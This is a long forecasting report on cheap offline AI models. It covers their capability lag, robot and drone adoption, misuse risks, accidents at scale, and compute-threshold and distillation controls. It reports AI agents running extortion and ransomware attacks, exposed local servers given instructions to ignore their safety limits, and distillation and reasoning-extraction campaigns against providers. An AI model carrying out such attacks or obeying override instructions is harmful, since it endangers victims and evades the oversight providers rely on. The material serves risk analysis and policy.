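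The lag may also be growing. The best score for a small model in these data rose from 131.0 in December 2024 to 145.0 in April 2026, or about 10.5 points a year, while the frontier score rose 14 points a year. If both rates continue, the lag will grow by three months a year and reach about 21 months by the end of 2028.

The frontier took one year to go from a horizon of one hour, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, to 12 hours. Small models matched the frontier of early 2025 in April 2026. If they improve as fast as the frontier did, they will reach 12 hours in roughly April 2027, which is inside the range.

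METR's tasks are mostly programming and similar technical work. Models find it harder to click through office software, and the OS-Omni benchmark is a better starting point for forecasting that. Claude Opus 5.5, released in September 2026, completed 68.5% of OS-Omni's tasks, which take people 68 steps on average, or about nine minutes at eight seconds per step. If small models again lag by one to two years, one would match that result between September 2027 and September 2028. Nine-minute office tasks are a more modest forecast than 12-hour programming tasks, but a score of 68.5% would still be far above Qwen3.8-27B's 1.2%, which is itself a doubtful figure.

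### If the lag doubles or the frontier slows

If the lag is twice as long, at 24 to 48 months, small models would reach the 12-hour horizon between February 2028 and February 2030. Slower progress at the frontier wouldn't change those dates, because a frontier model has already reached 12 hours, but it would affect what small models can copy afterwards.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates that time horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, or grown about sevenfold a year. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* (2026) predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, perhaps towards the threefold yearly pace from before 2024. It argues that developers have been moving a growing share of their computing power to reinforcement learning, and that this share can't keep multiplying once it is large. After that, the computing power used for reinforcement learning can grow only as fast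 as the total.

The table gives the small model's horizon at the end of 2028, in eight-hour days and 40-hour weeks.

| Lag | Frontier horizon grows 7 times a year | Frontier horizon grows 3 times a year |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 12 weeks | 2.5 weeks |
| 24 months | 9 days | 4 days |
| 48 months | about 1 hour | about 1 hour |

The last row is the same in both columns because a 48-month lag goes back to the end of 2024, before any slowdown. Small models had roughly reached the end-of-2024 level by spring 2026, so a 48-month lag in 2028 would mean they had stopped improving. That seems unlikely unless companies stop publishing them.

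The other rows are extrapolations, because METR considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. The formula gives absurd results for later years. Even with threefold annual growth and a 24-month lag, it gives a horizon of 22 weeks at the end of 2031 and over a century of full-time work at the end of 2036. The forecasts for 2036 therefore rest on judgement.

### What other forecasters expect of digital AI

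*The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) predicts that a single RTX 5090 will run a model as capable as GLM-5.2 by late 2027. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion parameters and the card can hold 40 billion, so a model would have to match GLM-5.2 with about one-nineteenth of the parameters. At the rate of the densing law, that would take 15 months, until about September 2027. The frontier passed GLM-5.2's score on Epoch AI's index in November 2025, so the card would be about two years behind the frontier. Osman calls his forecast conservative, but he doesn't name a benchmark that would settle it, and he runs a company that helps customers use AI on their own hardware.

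Small models will have more to copy if the largest models keep improving. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, argues that computing power, investment, data and energy can all keep growing at their current rates until 2030. The largest models would then use about 1,000 times as much training compute as those of 2025. Epoch AI lists a loss of investor confidence, tight regulation and shortages of chips or energy as the most credible causes of a slowdown. It is much less sure that more computing power will make models reason reliably.

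*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that most of the panel's forecasts were for much slower change than the heads of AI companies were warning about. Roughly half of the variation in the forecasts came from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts.

In Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the same panel gave an 80% chance that most of its members will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. To qualify, AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If it arrives by 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a record of accurate predictions) in 2047. On that view, even frontier models will still fall short of that standard in some occupations in 2036,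 and small models will fall short in more. But a model could do a large part of ordinary office work without meeting that standard.

### How many robots there are

No series like METR's tracks physical work over time. According to Stanford Emerging Technology Review's *Robotics* (2026), how fast robotics progresses depends on good training data and on how well developers combine AI models with simulation and an understanding of the physical world.

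Sales figures show which robots buyers already find useful. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 59% of them in China. The federation, which represents the industry, expects 655,000 in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029, about 7% growth a year. Most of these robots repeat programmed movements and don't need a model that understands instructions. The federation's *Press Releases* (2026) reports that companies also bought almost 250,000 service robots in 2025, including 117,000 that move goods.

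The market for humanoid robots is much smaller, and analysts disagree on its size. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) gives their counts for the first half of 2026, except IDC's, which comes from *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026).

| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
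| Counterpoint Research | over 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| A Chinese industry alliance, Chinese makers only | over 30,000 |

Definitions probably explain some of the difference. The Chinese manufacturer Unitree, for example, objects when its rival Agibot counts robots on wheels as humanoids.

Few of these robots do factory work. According to Counterpoint figures in El Diario Web's *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6% went to entertainment, 27% to research and data collection, 19% to guiding visitors, 12.8% to manufacturing and 4.9% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together received about 3,900 robots, while factories install roughly 300,000 industrial robots in half a year. Smart Analytics Global says over 70% of humanoids went to "industrial and commercial" uses, but that category may include shows and shopping centres.

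### What self-driving cars suggest about reliability

In 2004 the US defence research agency DARPA held a desert race for driverless vehicles, and the best one covered about 7 of the 142 miles. Five vehicles finished the next race in 2005. Another 15 years passed before Waymo opened a driverless taxi service to the public in part of Phoenix. By spring 2025 Waymo provided more than 250,000 paid rides a week, but only in a few cities.

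Many past forecasts were far too early. In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road in 2020.

The cars did improve steadily. Reports filed in California by Google and later Waymo show that test drivers had to take over about once every 1,250 miles in 2015 and once every 30,000 miles in 2020, so the distance between takeovers doubled about every 13 months. This figure is rough because the companies had some freedom in deciding which takeovers to report. METR estimated in 2025 that Tesla's driving software was improving more slowly, doubling in reliability about every 20 months.

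Assuming robots improve at these rates from the end of 2026, we can estimate when they will fail only once in 100 attempts.

| Job | Failure rate in 2026 | Halvings needed | Date for a 1% failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practised job on a table (TurboVLA, real robot) | 12.5% | 3.6 | 2030 to 2033 |
| Varied tasks in simulated homes (Ash) | 69% | 6.1 | 2033 to 2037 |

A failure rate of 1% instead of 12.5% would make a big difference in a factory. At 12.5%, an arm that makes 2,880 movements in a shift fails 360 times. If a worker needs two minutes to fix each failure, that is 12 hours of work, which is longer than the shift. At 1%, it is about an hour. A robot around children needs a rate of dangerous failures much lower than 1%, even if occasionally dropping a sock doesn't matter.

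Home robots could take more or less time to develop than self-driving cars did. They may take longer because a kitchen has no equivalent of lanes, signs and traffic rules. But most robot mistakes are less dangerous than a crash, and a developer can let a slow, light arm practise unsupervised. Home robots will probably start the way Waymo's cars did, in a small mapped area with people who can advise them remotely. When the robot maker 1X announced its $20,000 Neo in October 2025, it planned for remote operators to guide the robot through chores it couldn't yet do alone.

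### Forecasts for robots

On the forecasting website Metaculus, 112 forecasters give a 74% chance that a general-purpose robot able to learn new tasks from video will be on sale for under $20,000 before 2030 (*Before 2030, will a commercially available, general-purpose robot*). Some humanoids already cost less than that, so the price condition is the easy one to meet. A robot could learn a task from video and still fail at it one time in five.

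In a 2023 survey by Lehdonvirta, Shi and colleagues, 65 AI experts from Britain and Japan estimated on average that machines could take over 39% of the time people spend on housework within ten years. The experts gave the highest figure, 59%, to grocery shopping, which includes ordering online. They gave physical childcare 21%.

The roboticist Rodney Brooks is more sceptical. His 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* argues that people rely on touch for fine handwork, and that robots can't learn such work from video, which doesn't record touch. This is a good reason to expect progress in homes to come later than estimated if robots keep learning mainly from images.

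The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026) reports that Counterpoint expects sales of over 50,000 humanoid robots in 2026, and that industry and services will become the main buyers within five years. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports that Smart Analytics Global expects sales of about 60,000 in 2026 and half a million by 2030.

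Bank of America's estimates are higher still, at 90,000 in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. Banks and manufacturers have an interest in these forecasts because they profit from enthusiasm about robots. The same article, The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026), reports that the International Federation of Robotics counted only about 7,000 sales in 2025 for industrial and professional use. Many of those robots went to researchers or were used to collect training data. Some carmakers were testing one or two, and others were testing dozens.

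The next table starts from 60,000 humanoid robots in 2026 and applies three growth rates. The middle rate roughly matches the growth in electric car sales from 2015 to 2024, and the fastest is the rate that Smart Analytics Global's forecast implies.

| Yearly growth | Sold in 2028 | Sold in 2031 | Sold in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 86,000 | 150,000 | 370,000 |
| 45% | 126,000 | 385,000 | 2.5 million |
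| 70% | 173,000 | 850,000 | 12 million |

Buyers will sustain the higher rates only if the robots do useful work, because there are only so many trade fairs to perform at.

### Drones

Manufacturers already make drones in huge numbers. Ukraine alone produced well over a million in 2024, according to its government. A new ability can therefore spread through a software update or an added circuit board, without new factories.

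Power is a smaller obstacle than it used to be. A 900-gram camera drone uses roughly 115 watts to hover, and the $399 Jetson board uses up to 25 watts. Powering the board would shorten the flight by almost a fifth, and its weight would shorten it further. That is acceptable for a drone that needs a small vision-language model to search for something described in words, such as a blue boat with a broken mast.

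The forecast for drones depends mostly on how well that search will work in bad light, in smoke or over unfamiliar ground. There is no public series of test results from which to estimate this. The training that helps robot arms cope with changed scenes should also help drones, and frequent use in war gives developers data and money.

### From ability to everyday use

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy, even if its abilities improve quickly. Developers have to turn a new method into useful products, and firms then have to reorganise their work around those products. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electricity, because owners first had to redesign buildings and jobs around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the longest delays where mistakes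 are dangerous. They also distinguish between how many people have used AI and how much they use it. In August 2024, 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it was involved in only 0.5 to 3.5% of working hours.

Industrial robots support their case. General Motors installed the first one in 1961. More than 60 years later, the International Federation of Robotics counts 152 robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers worldwide. South Korea has 1,066, so the world average could rise sevenfold without any new technology.

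Small software agents face fewer obstacles to adoption. People can download a model to computers they already own, and firms can keep their existing programs because an agent can click through them. People who work alone also don't need a purchasing department's approval, so individuals will probably adopt agents years before large firms let agents handle payments unsupervised.

The fastest forecasts assume that AI will also speed up its own adoption. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, superhuman AI directs the conversion of car factories until they produce about a million robots a month. These forecasts differ from Narayanan and Kapoor's view largely on whether AI can take over the slow parts of adoption, such as testing products, redesigning jobs and winning people's trust. If it can, the history of electricity is a poor guide to how fast AI will spread. Frontier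 models would have to do most of that work, and small models would benefit later.

Even then, manufacturers would have to build the robots. In Metaculus' *Laborers and Movers*, the professional forecaster Yann Riviere points out that replacing seven million jobs would take a lot of them. At Bank of America's figure of 1.2 million robots a year, with one robot per job, that would take almost six years of world production, assuming no robot breaks down and nobody else buys one.

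### Three scenarios

In the slow scenario, small models fall further behind the frontier, and robots improve half as fast as Waymo's cars did. The middle scenario assumes that small models lag the frontier by 12 to 24 months and uses the reliability estimates above. In the fast scenario, small models stay within a year of a fast-moving frontier, and robots learn new jobs from video.

The three kinds of work could follow different scenarios. The middle scenario seems most likely for office tasks. Home robots seem more likely to fall between the slow and middle scenarios, because their estimate starts from simulations and real homes are harder. The table describes what the machines can do, and widespread use would come later.

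| Scenario | Work | End of 2028 | End of 2031 | End of 2036 | Early sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Office tasks | Short tasks in familiar programs | Most one-hour tasks, with a person checking | A day's work in familiar programs | Small models still finish under 20% of OS-Omni tasks at the end of 2027 |
| Slow | Home and factory robots | A few practised jobs behind fences | More practised jobs; home robots need remote operators | A few chores in prepared homes | Most humanoids still go to shows and research in 2028 |
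| Slow | Drones | Follow a target that a person selects | Inspect known sites without a radio link | Search open ground for a few kinds of object | Onboard models still fail in independent tests when light or terrain changes |
| Middle | Office tasks | Two-thirds of ten-minute tasks in unfamiliar programs; half of day-long programming tasks | Projects of several weeks, with regular checks | Most routine computer work, with facts looked up | A small model passes 50% on OS-Omni by early 2028 |
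| Middle | Home and factory robots | Practised jobs in many factories | About 1% failures on practised jobs; home trials | Several chores in ordinary homes, with occasional help | One model succeeds at over half of its tasks in 100 unfamiliar homes by 2029 |
| Middle | Drones | Finish a flight after losing the link | Find an object from a written description | Search large areas in groups, with a person approving actions | Independent tests of search by description report misses as well as hits |
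| Fast | Office tasks | Programming projects of several weeks | Projects of several months | Nearly all computer work that doesn't need a person's authority | Small models stay within 12 months of the frontier on private tests through 2027 |
| Fast | Home and factory robots | Learn simple factory jobs from video | Common chores in many homes | General help in homes and small workshops | Factories place repeat orders for thousands of humanoids by 2028 |
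| Fast | Drones | Search by description with a cheap onboard computer | Groups divide up a search themselves | Plan and carry out long missions | A drone with a $400 computer finds described objects on unfamiliar ground in a public test by 2027 |

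## What harm becomes easier when capable models are cheap and run offline?

Cheap offline models lower the cost of fraud, propaganda and simple hacking. Because these models run on the user's own computer, AI companies don't get the usage logs that help them catch the people responsible. Investigators have traced few attacks to such models so far. Attackers may rarely use them, or the models may leave too little evidence to trace.

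Agents also make mistakes even when no one attacks them, and these mistakes add up when thousands of people run the same model. Without logs, both misuse and mistakes are harder to count.

### The computing power a campaign needs

Puri, the RAND researcher who set the 30-billion-parameter limit for "low-compute" models, first measured how quickly useful models are shrinking. Puri used scores for more than 5,000 open models on a Hugging Face leaderboard and averaged each model's results on six benchmarks. Among models that averaged above 35%, the 25th-percentile size fell about tenfold in a year, close to the elevenfold fall that the densing law implies. The best model on the leaderboard averaged 52%. Puri acknowledges that developers may have tuned their models for these tests.

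Puri then estimated the computing needs of four kinds of campaign, using real cases to set the scale:

| Campaign | Real case | Output in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent emails | Ubiquiti, an American company that lost over $46 million in 2015 | about 10 emails to each of 1,000 employees |
| Disinformation | the "Brexit botnet" of 13,000 automated accounts | about 65,000 posts in two weeks |
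| Impersonation by phone | voice-cloning scams | a spoken reply within one or two seconds |
| Sexual extortion | DeepNude, a 2019 program that made fake nude images | about 100,000 images |

To get these estimates, Puri measured the work needed to generate one image, speech clip or passage of text on a V100, an older NVIDIA data-centre chip. Puri then multiplied the results by the size of each campaign and repeated the calculation many times with different model sizes and message lengths. To allow for work the simulation left out, Puri raised the upper estimates tenfold.

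One V100 or Apple's M2 Ultra, a desktop chip, could handle large parts of the resulting ranges. Ten V100s, which Puri says cost a few thousand dollars second-hand, would be enough for even the upper estimates. A rough check supports this. At 75 tokens each, 65,000 posts come to 4.9 million tokens. A gaming card that generates 100 tokens per second would produce them in under 14 hours, using about $1.20 of electricity.

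Puri concludes that governments can't stop such campaigns by tightening limits on computing power, because legitimate work needs more of it. The paper's example is a run of AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, which took an estimated 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁸ FLOP for 559 proteins. By the usual formula of 2 × parameters × tokens, a 7-billion-parameter model would need about 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP to write the botnet's posts, and a 30-billion-parameter model about 3 × 10¹⁷, which is within AlphaFold's range.

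Puri also claims that all five everyday workloads in the comparison need more computing than any of the campaigns. That doesn't match the paper's table, which gives at most 10¹⁴ FLOP for a day of call-centre transcription and 10¹⁵ for a day of email screening. The conclusion still holds, because a limit low enough to stop the botnet would also stop the protein research.

The study's main weakness is that it measures computing load and doesn't test whether a campaign would succeed. Generating the text may be the easiest part of an email or botnet campaign. The email simulation assumes the attacker already controls the company accounts that send the messages, and a botnet needs thousands of social media accounts that the platforms don't close.

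Puri cites some evidence that small models' output is good enough to persuade or deceive people. In one experiment, models with as few as 7 billion parameters were as politically persuasive as many larger ones. In others, people recognised fake faces or voices only about 60% of the time. But the evidence on fraudulent emails comes from Claude 3.5, a closed model that users can't run on their own computers.

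### Deliberate misuse so far

DeepNude is the clearest documented case of harm from a small model. It didn't need a frontier model, or even a language model. People downloaded the program more than 95,000 times in its first week, and copies appeared elsewhere after the original page closed. Puri reports that these copies still contribute to sexual extortion.

In recent hacking cases, investigators can often tell that an attacker used AI but not which model. IBM's *A Slopoly start to AI-enhanced ransomware attacks* describes malware that a criminal group used in early 2026 to keep access to a server for more than a week. The code's long comments and tidy variable names suggested that a language model had written it, and its quality suggested a less advanced one. The comments also called the program "polymorphic", but it couldn't change its own code, as that term implies. According to The Hacker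 News' *Hive0163 Uses AI-Assisted Slopoly Malware for Persistent Access in Ransomware Attacks* (2026), IBM didn't consider the malware a new or sophisticated threat but thought that such tools save attackers time.

Other attackers have let an agent do more of the work. Help Net Security's *JadePuffer returns with ransomware built to target AI models and infrastructure* (2026) describes an extortion operation that an AI agent carried out from start to finish, correcting its own failures very quickly. In Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools*, the security company Bitdefender describes an attack that a person and an agent carried out together. Neither account shows that the agent ran on a small offline model.

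Criminals still seem to prefer hosted models. Transmit Security, a security vendor, cites a CrowdStrike finding that criminal forums mentioned ChatGPT 550% more often than any other model. Mentions are a poor measure of use, but the preference would make sense, because users don't need their own hardware to run a hosted model, and it is usually more capable.

Many of these crimes are also old. Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, described what his team had found as "new tools to do the same old job" in *Evolution, not revolution*. Sceptics similarly argue that generative AI makes terrorists more efficient without transforming what they can do, and that a determined person could find most of the information with a search engine. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* accepts much of this but draws a different conclusion, because terrorists have historically preferred tools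 that are cheap, simple and easy to adapt, and a local model is all three.

Small models can increase harm just by making criminals more efficient. A fraudster who used to write 50 careful emails a week can now send thousands. In crimes that depend on text, images or speech, a small model mainly helps criminals produce more material and write or speak fluently in foreign languages.

### Where skill and materials are still the obstacle

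Laboratory work is harder for AI to simplify. In the summer of 2025, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices access to a fully equipped laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). All of them could use the internet, and half could also use frontier models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. The main outcome was whether they completed three tasks that together stand in for producing a virus from its genetic sequence.

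Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), which was not a significant difference. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. A later analysis pooling all five tasks in the study estimated that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also tended to get further through the procedures. But the models often gave the wrong sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource.

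If small models lag the frontier by one to two years, they will reach the general level of the models in this trial between mid-2026 and mid-2027. They would probably help a beginner less than those models, because they recall fewer obscure facts. Someone working alone would also have to find the laboratory and materials that Hong and colleagues supplied.

AI seems to help beginners much more with biology they can do on a computer than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a study of eight sets of digital tasks in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Laboratory robots could extend some of that advantage to physical work. In *ABC-Bench* (2026), OpenAI's o4-mini wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble DNA. A robot reduces the need for manual skill, but its user still needs the machine, the materials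 and a place to work.

### Accidents in large numbers

ekr (2026), in *AI Security Policy*, points out that models can misbehave and cause serious damage even when nobody is trying to trick them. Wide use turns rare errors into daily events. Suppose 100,000 people each let an agent make ten payments a day, and one payment in 10,000 goes wrong. That makes 100 wrong payments a day, but each owner sees one only about every three years. A company hosting the agent could spot the pattern in its logs. If everyone runs their own copy, it may take much longer for anybody to notice.

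No public count of accidents caused by small-model agents appears to exist. The closest evidence comes from connected robots, where one fault can affect a whole product line. In February 2026, engineer Sammy Azdoufal was building an app to steer a DJI robot vacuum with a games controller. According to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*, he accidentally gained control of about 6,700 vacuums around the world and access to their floor plans and live video. The fault was in DJI's servers, so a better model in the vacuum would not have prevented the incident.

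Security flaws are common in other consumer robots too. *Cybersecurity AI* (2026) reports 38 flaws, 30 of them high-severity or critical, found with an AI tool in three products, including a robot lawnmower. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026) finds that the security of four-legged robots varies greatly between makers, treating Boston Dynamics' Spot as the benchmark and describing flaws that affect whole fleets of Unitree's robots. In August 2026, a researcher disclosed two ways to take over Unitree's G1 EDU humanoid. There was no confirmed software update to fix them at the time, according to SC Media's *Two root remote code execution flaws found in Unitree G1 EDU robot*.

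Most of these flaws don't involve a language model, but an intruder can do more with a robot that follows plain-language instructions than with one that only mows a lawn.

### Misuse that no provider sees

*Evolution, not revolution* reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 malicious networks by October 2025, by spotting suspicious requests and closing the accounts behind them. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes a ban on a group of accounts, probably Chinese, that posed as Americans to campaign against data centres.

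This method already misses some activity because many operators use several models. Axios' *Foreign adversaries are using multiple AI tools to power hacks* (2025) reports that operators typically planned with ChatGPT and carried out the plan with other models, so each provider could see only part of the work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a smear campaign that may have used locally run models. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan the campaign, which targeted the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, but ChatGPT refused. Weeks later, the same user asked it to edit a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had gone ahead without its help. Other reports from this user described hundreds of staff and the use of local open-weight models such as DeepSeek and Qwen, though OpenAI couldn't confirm that claim. OpenAI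 learned of the operation only because the user asked ChatGPT for help with the reports.

The campaign seems to have achieved little. Its YouTube videos got fewer than ten views each, and the user reported that social media platforms removed almost 200 of its accounts within days. OpenAI concluded that in the operations it studied, the popularity of the accounts that posted the material mattered more than the use of AI-generated content. The account removals also show that a platform can detect a campaign without logs from the AI model.

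SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers*, a joint project with the internet-scanning company Censys, is the best measurement of how many models run outside providers' control. Over 293 days, it found 175,108 computers in 130 countries that ran models with the program Ollama and were reachable from the internet. About 48% of these computers offered tool calling. Most of the models were small, most commonly 8 to 14 billion parameters, and 72% of the versions found used 4-bit weights.

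These figures measure exposure, and very few of the computers showed any sign of misuse. At least 201 had a standard instruction telling the model to ignore its safety limits. More than a third of the computers appeared in the scans only once, while a core of about 23,000 accounted for most of the activity. Ollama accepts requests only from the computer it runs on unless the owner changes a setting, so the scans missed owners who hadn't changed it. The total number of local models is therefore larger by an unknown amount.

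Offline models would also remove one clue that defenders use to find malicious software, the internet addresses of AI providers. Help Net Security's *Researchers uncover malware that uses AI to choose its next move* (2026) describes a Cisco Talos tool that searches files for these addresses and other traces, such as built-in prompts. The tool found a program that chooses its next step by a vote among four commercial models. The copy Talos examined had only placeholder passwords for those services, so nobody has seen it complete an attack.

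If the program that Talos found carried its own model, it wouldn't need the providers' addresses, but its size would make it far easier to spot. The program is 16.4 MB, while a 9-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes up 4.5 GB. An attacker can avoid this problem by running the model on their own computer and sending only commands to the victim's.

### What defenders gain

A robot maker could have used the same kind of AI tool to find the 38 flaws before its product went on sale. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) recommends promoting such defensive uses because many usual safeguards stop working once a developer publishes a model's weights. Small models suit routine checks such as screening email, and a hospital can run one without sending patients' messages to another company.

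Defenders benefit only if they fix the flaws they find. The agent in the JadePuffer case relied partly on a flaw from 2021 that the victim had never repaired. The investigators, from the security company Sysdig, say that agents make it almost free to try every old flaw. That puts small firms without IT staff at greater risk. A well-run company may gain more than attackers do, since it can also pay for frontier models, while an attacker who stays offline is limited to models that are months or years behind.

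Puri expects defence to work better against digital attacks than against a biological one, where people would have to produce a vaccine and distribute it to a whole population.

### The benefits of local models

Privacy is the most obvious benefit. ekr notes that people who use a hosted model have to send it their data and trust the provider. With a local model, a lawyer's agent can read a client's files without sending them anywhere. The user still has to trust whoever trained the model.

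Other software on the device can undo this benefit. *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025), which shares its main title with the later study on consumer robots, found that Unitree's G1 humanoid sent sensor and status data to outside servers every five minutes without telling its operator. Running the robot's model locally would not have stopped these transmissions.

A local model also keeps working during an internet outage, and after a provider raises its prices or closes an account. That protects a clinic with a bad connection. But SentinelLABS observes that no central action can switch off models spread across thousands of networks. A developer therefore can't recall a model that turns out to be dangerous. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) weighs this problem against the value of open weights for research and wider access.

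Lower cost is a benefit mainly for firms that keep the hardware busy with narrow jobs.

Local models also make their users less dependent on a few large companies. Despite its warnings about terrorism, the Combating Terrorism Center calls open models among the most valuable developments in the field. They let countries that will never build a frontier laboratory run capable systems on their own computers and under their own laws. But this independence is only partial, because most users still rely on a few developers for new models. Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2 were the three most common model families in every count SentinelLABS made.

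## Can access to these abilities still be restricted?

Developers and governments can still slow the spread of a new ability, usually by months and sometimes by a year or two, but none of today's controls can keep it off home computers permanently. Since nobody can recall downloaded weights, a control has to work earlier, while a developer is training a model, copying a better one or deciding whether to publish.

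### Compute thresholds

A compute threshold puts legal duties on the developer of any model trained with more than a set number of FLOP. The usual estimate for a language model is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Qwen3-8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 36 trillion tokens, so its training took 6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (36 × 10¹²), or about 1.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Rule | Threshold | Main duties above it | Qwen3-8B's compute, relative to the threshold |
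|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose model | 10²³ FLOP | copyright policy, summary of training data | 17 times |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk | 10²⁵ FLOP | assess and reduce serious risks, report incidents | 17% |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ FLOP | publish safety information, report incidents | 1.7% |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | 10²⁶ FLOP | similar to California's | 1.7% |

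The 10²³ figure comes from a guideline that the European Commission published in 2025. The main duties in both American laws apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A small model can hardly reach the EU's compute threshold for systemic risk. A dense model trained on 36 trillion tokens would need 46 billion parameters to reach it, more than an RTX 5090 can hold by Epoch AI's estimate. Mixture-of-experts models take less compute to train than dense models of the same size, because only their active parameters count in the formula. DeepSeek's 671-billion-parameter V3, the basis for R1, used 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens, or 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is still below the threshold. The Commission can also classify a model as a systemic risk because of its abilities or its number of users, but only if somebody notices the danger first.

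Lowering the threshold would help only briefly. If the compute needed for a given ability falls threefold a year, the lowest of the estimates given earlier, a model as good as Qwen3-8B could be trained with less than 10²³ FLOP after 2.6 years. If it falls tenfold a year, that takes 15 months. Regulators who worry about one particular ability would therefore have to keep lowering the threshold, while those who want to watch the frontier have to keep raising it because frontier models use more and more compute. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reports that training compute at the frontier has doubled about every six months, and cites a proposal to raise the EU's threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP.

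Distillation is a further problem. The EU counts the compute a developer uses to generate synthetic training data, but not the compute used to train the teacher model. New York's legislature tried to close this gap in 2025 with the RAISE Act. As first passed, the act also covered distilled copies of frontier models if the compute for the copy cost more than $5 million. Later amendments moved the act towards California's law, which has no such clause.

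The choice of wording hardly matters for small models, because the original clause would have missed nearly all of them. By the higher of the earlier estimates, distilling a large model into one with 8 billion parameters takes about 6,200 H100-hours, which costs about $19,000 at $3 an hour. Even pre-training Qwen3-8B would cost only about $3.8 million.

Regulators also have to trust the developers' own figures. Ansari finds that the EU, the US and the UK all lack an independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records could help, but they don't cover computers that a developer owns. Chips that count their own operations would take 18 months to 4 years to develop and another 4 years to spread widely, so they could be common between mid-2032 and the end of 2034 if work began now. In the meantime, spreading training over many sites, as Kryś and colleagues describe, would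 make large runs harder to detect.

None of these thresholds bans the publication of weights. For small models, they are mainly useful as a warning. Developers have to test frontier models that cross a threshold, and governments can learn from the results what a home computer may be able to do a year or two later.

### Limits on distillation

OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing models, as The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* reports. The restriction is contractual. A developer probably holds no copyright in its model's answers, because American copyright law requires a human author, according to legal analysts cited in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

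A general ban on distillation would be very hard to enforce. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, points out that any paying customer can turn a model's answers into training data, and that American companies routinely distil their own models. He wants the United States to punish large-scale fraud without restricting the technique.

Providers therefore try to spot copying while it happens. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of these, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. All three sought skills that matter for agents, such as reasoning, coding and using tools, and Moonshot also sought help building agents that operate computers.

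The average is fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which an ordinary customer could easily reach. Anthropic therefore looks for patterns across accounts, such as thousands of similar requests about one narrow skill. It has also tightened identity checks and shares what it finds with other AI companies. But companies that copy models can adapt quickly. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved almost half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

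A model's written reasoning is worth hiding because it is more valuable than the final answer. Training on written reasoning made the small models distilled from R1 so good at mathematics. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt, begun by early July, to extract this hidden reasoning. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, reports that Anthropic added protections for its models' reasoning in October.

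Sources disagree about how much Chinese developers depend on copying. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of these companies' strategy in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). Two people familiar with the developers' work told Reuters that engineering, algorithms and data mattered too. Moonshot has denied that the improvements in Kimi K3 came from distillation.

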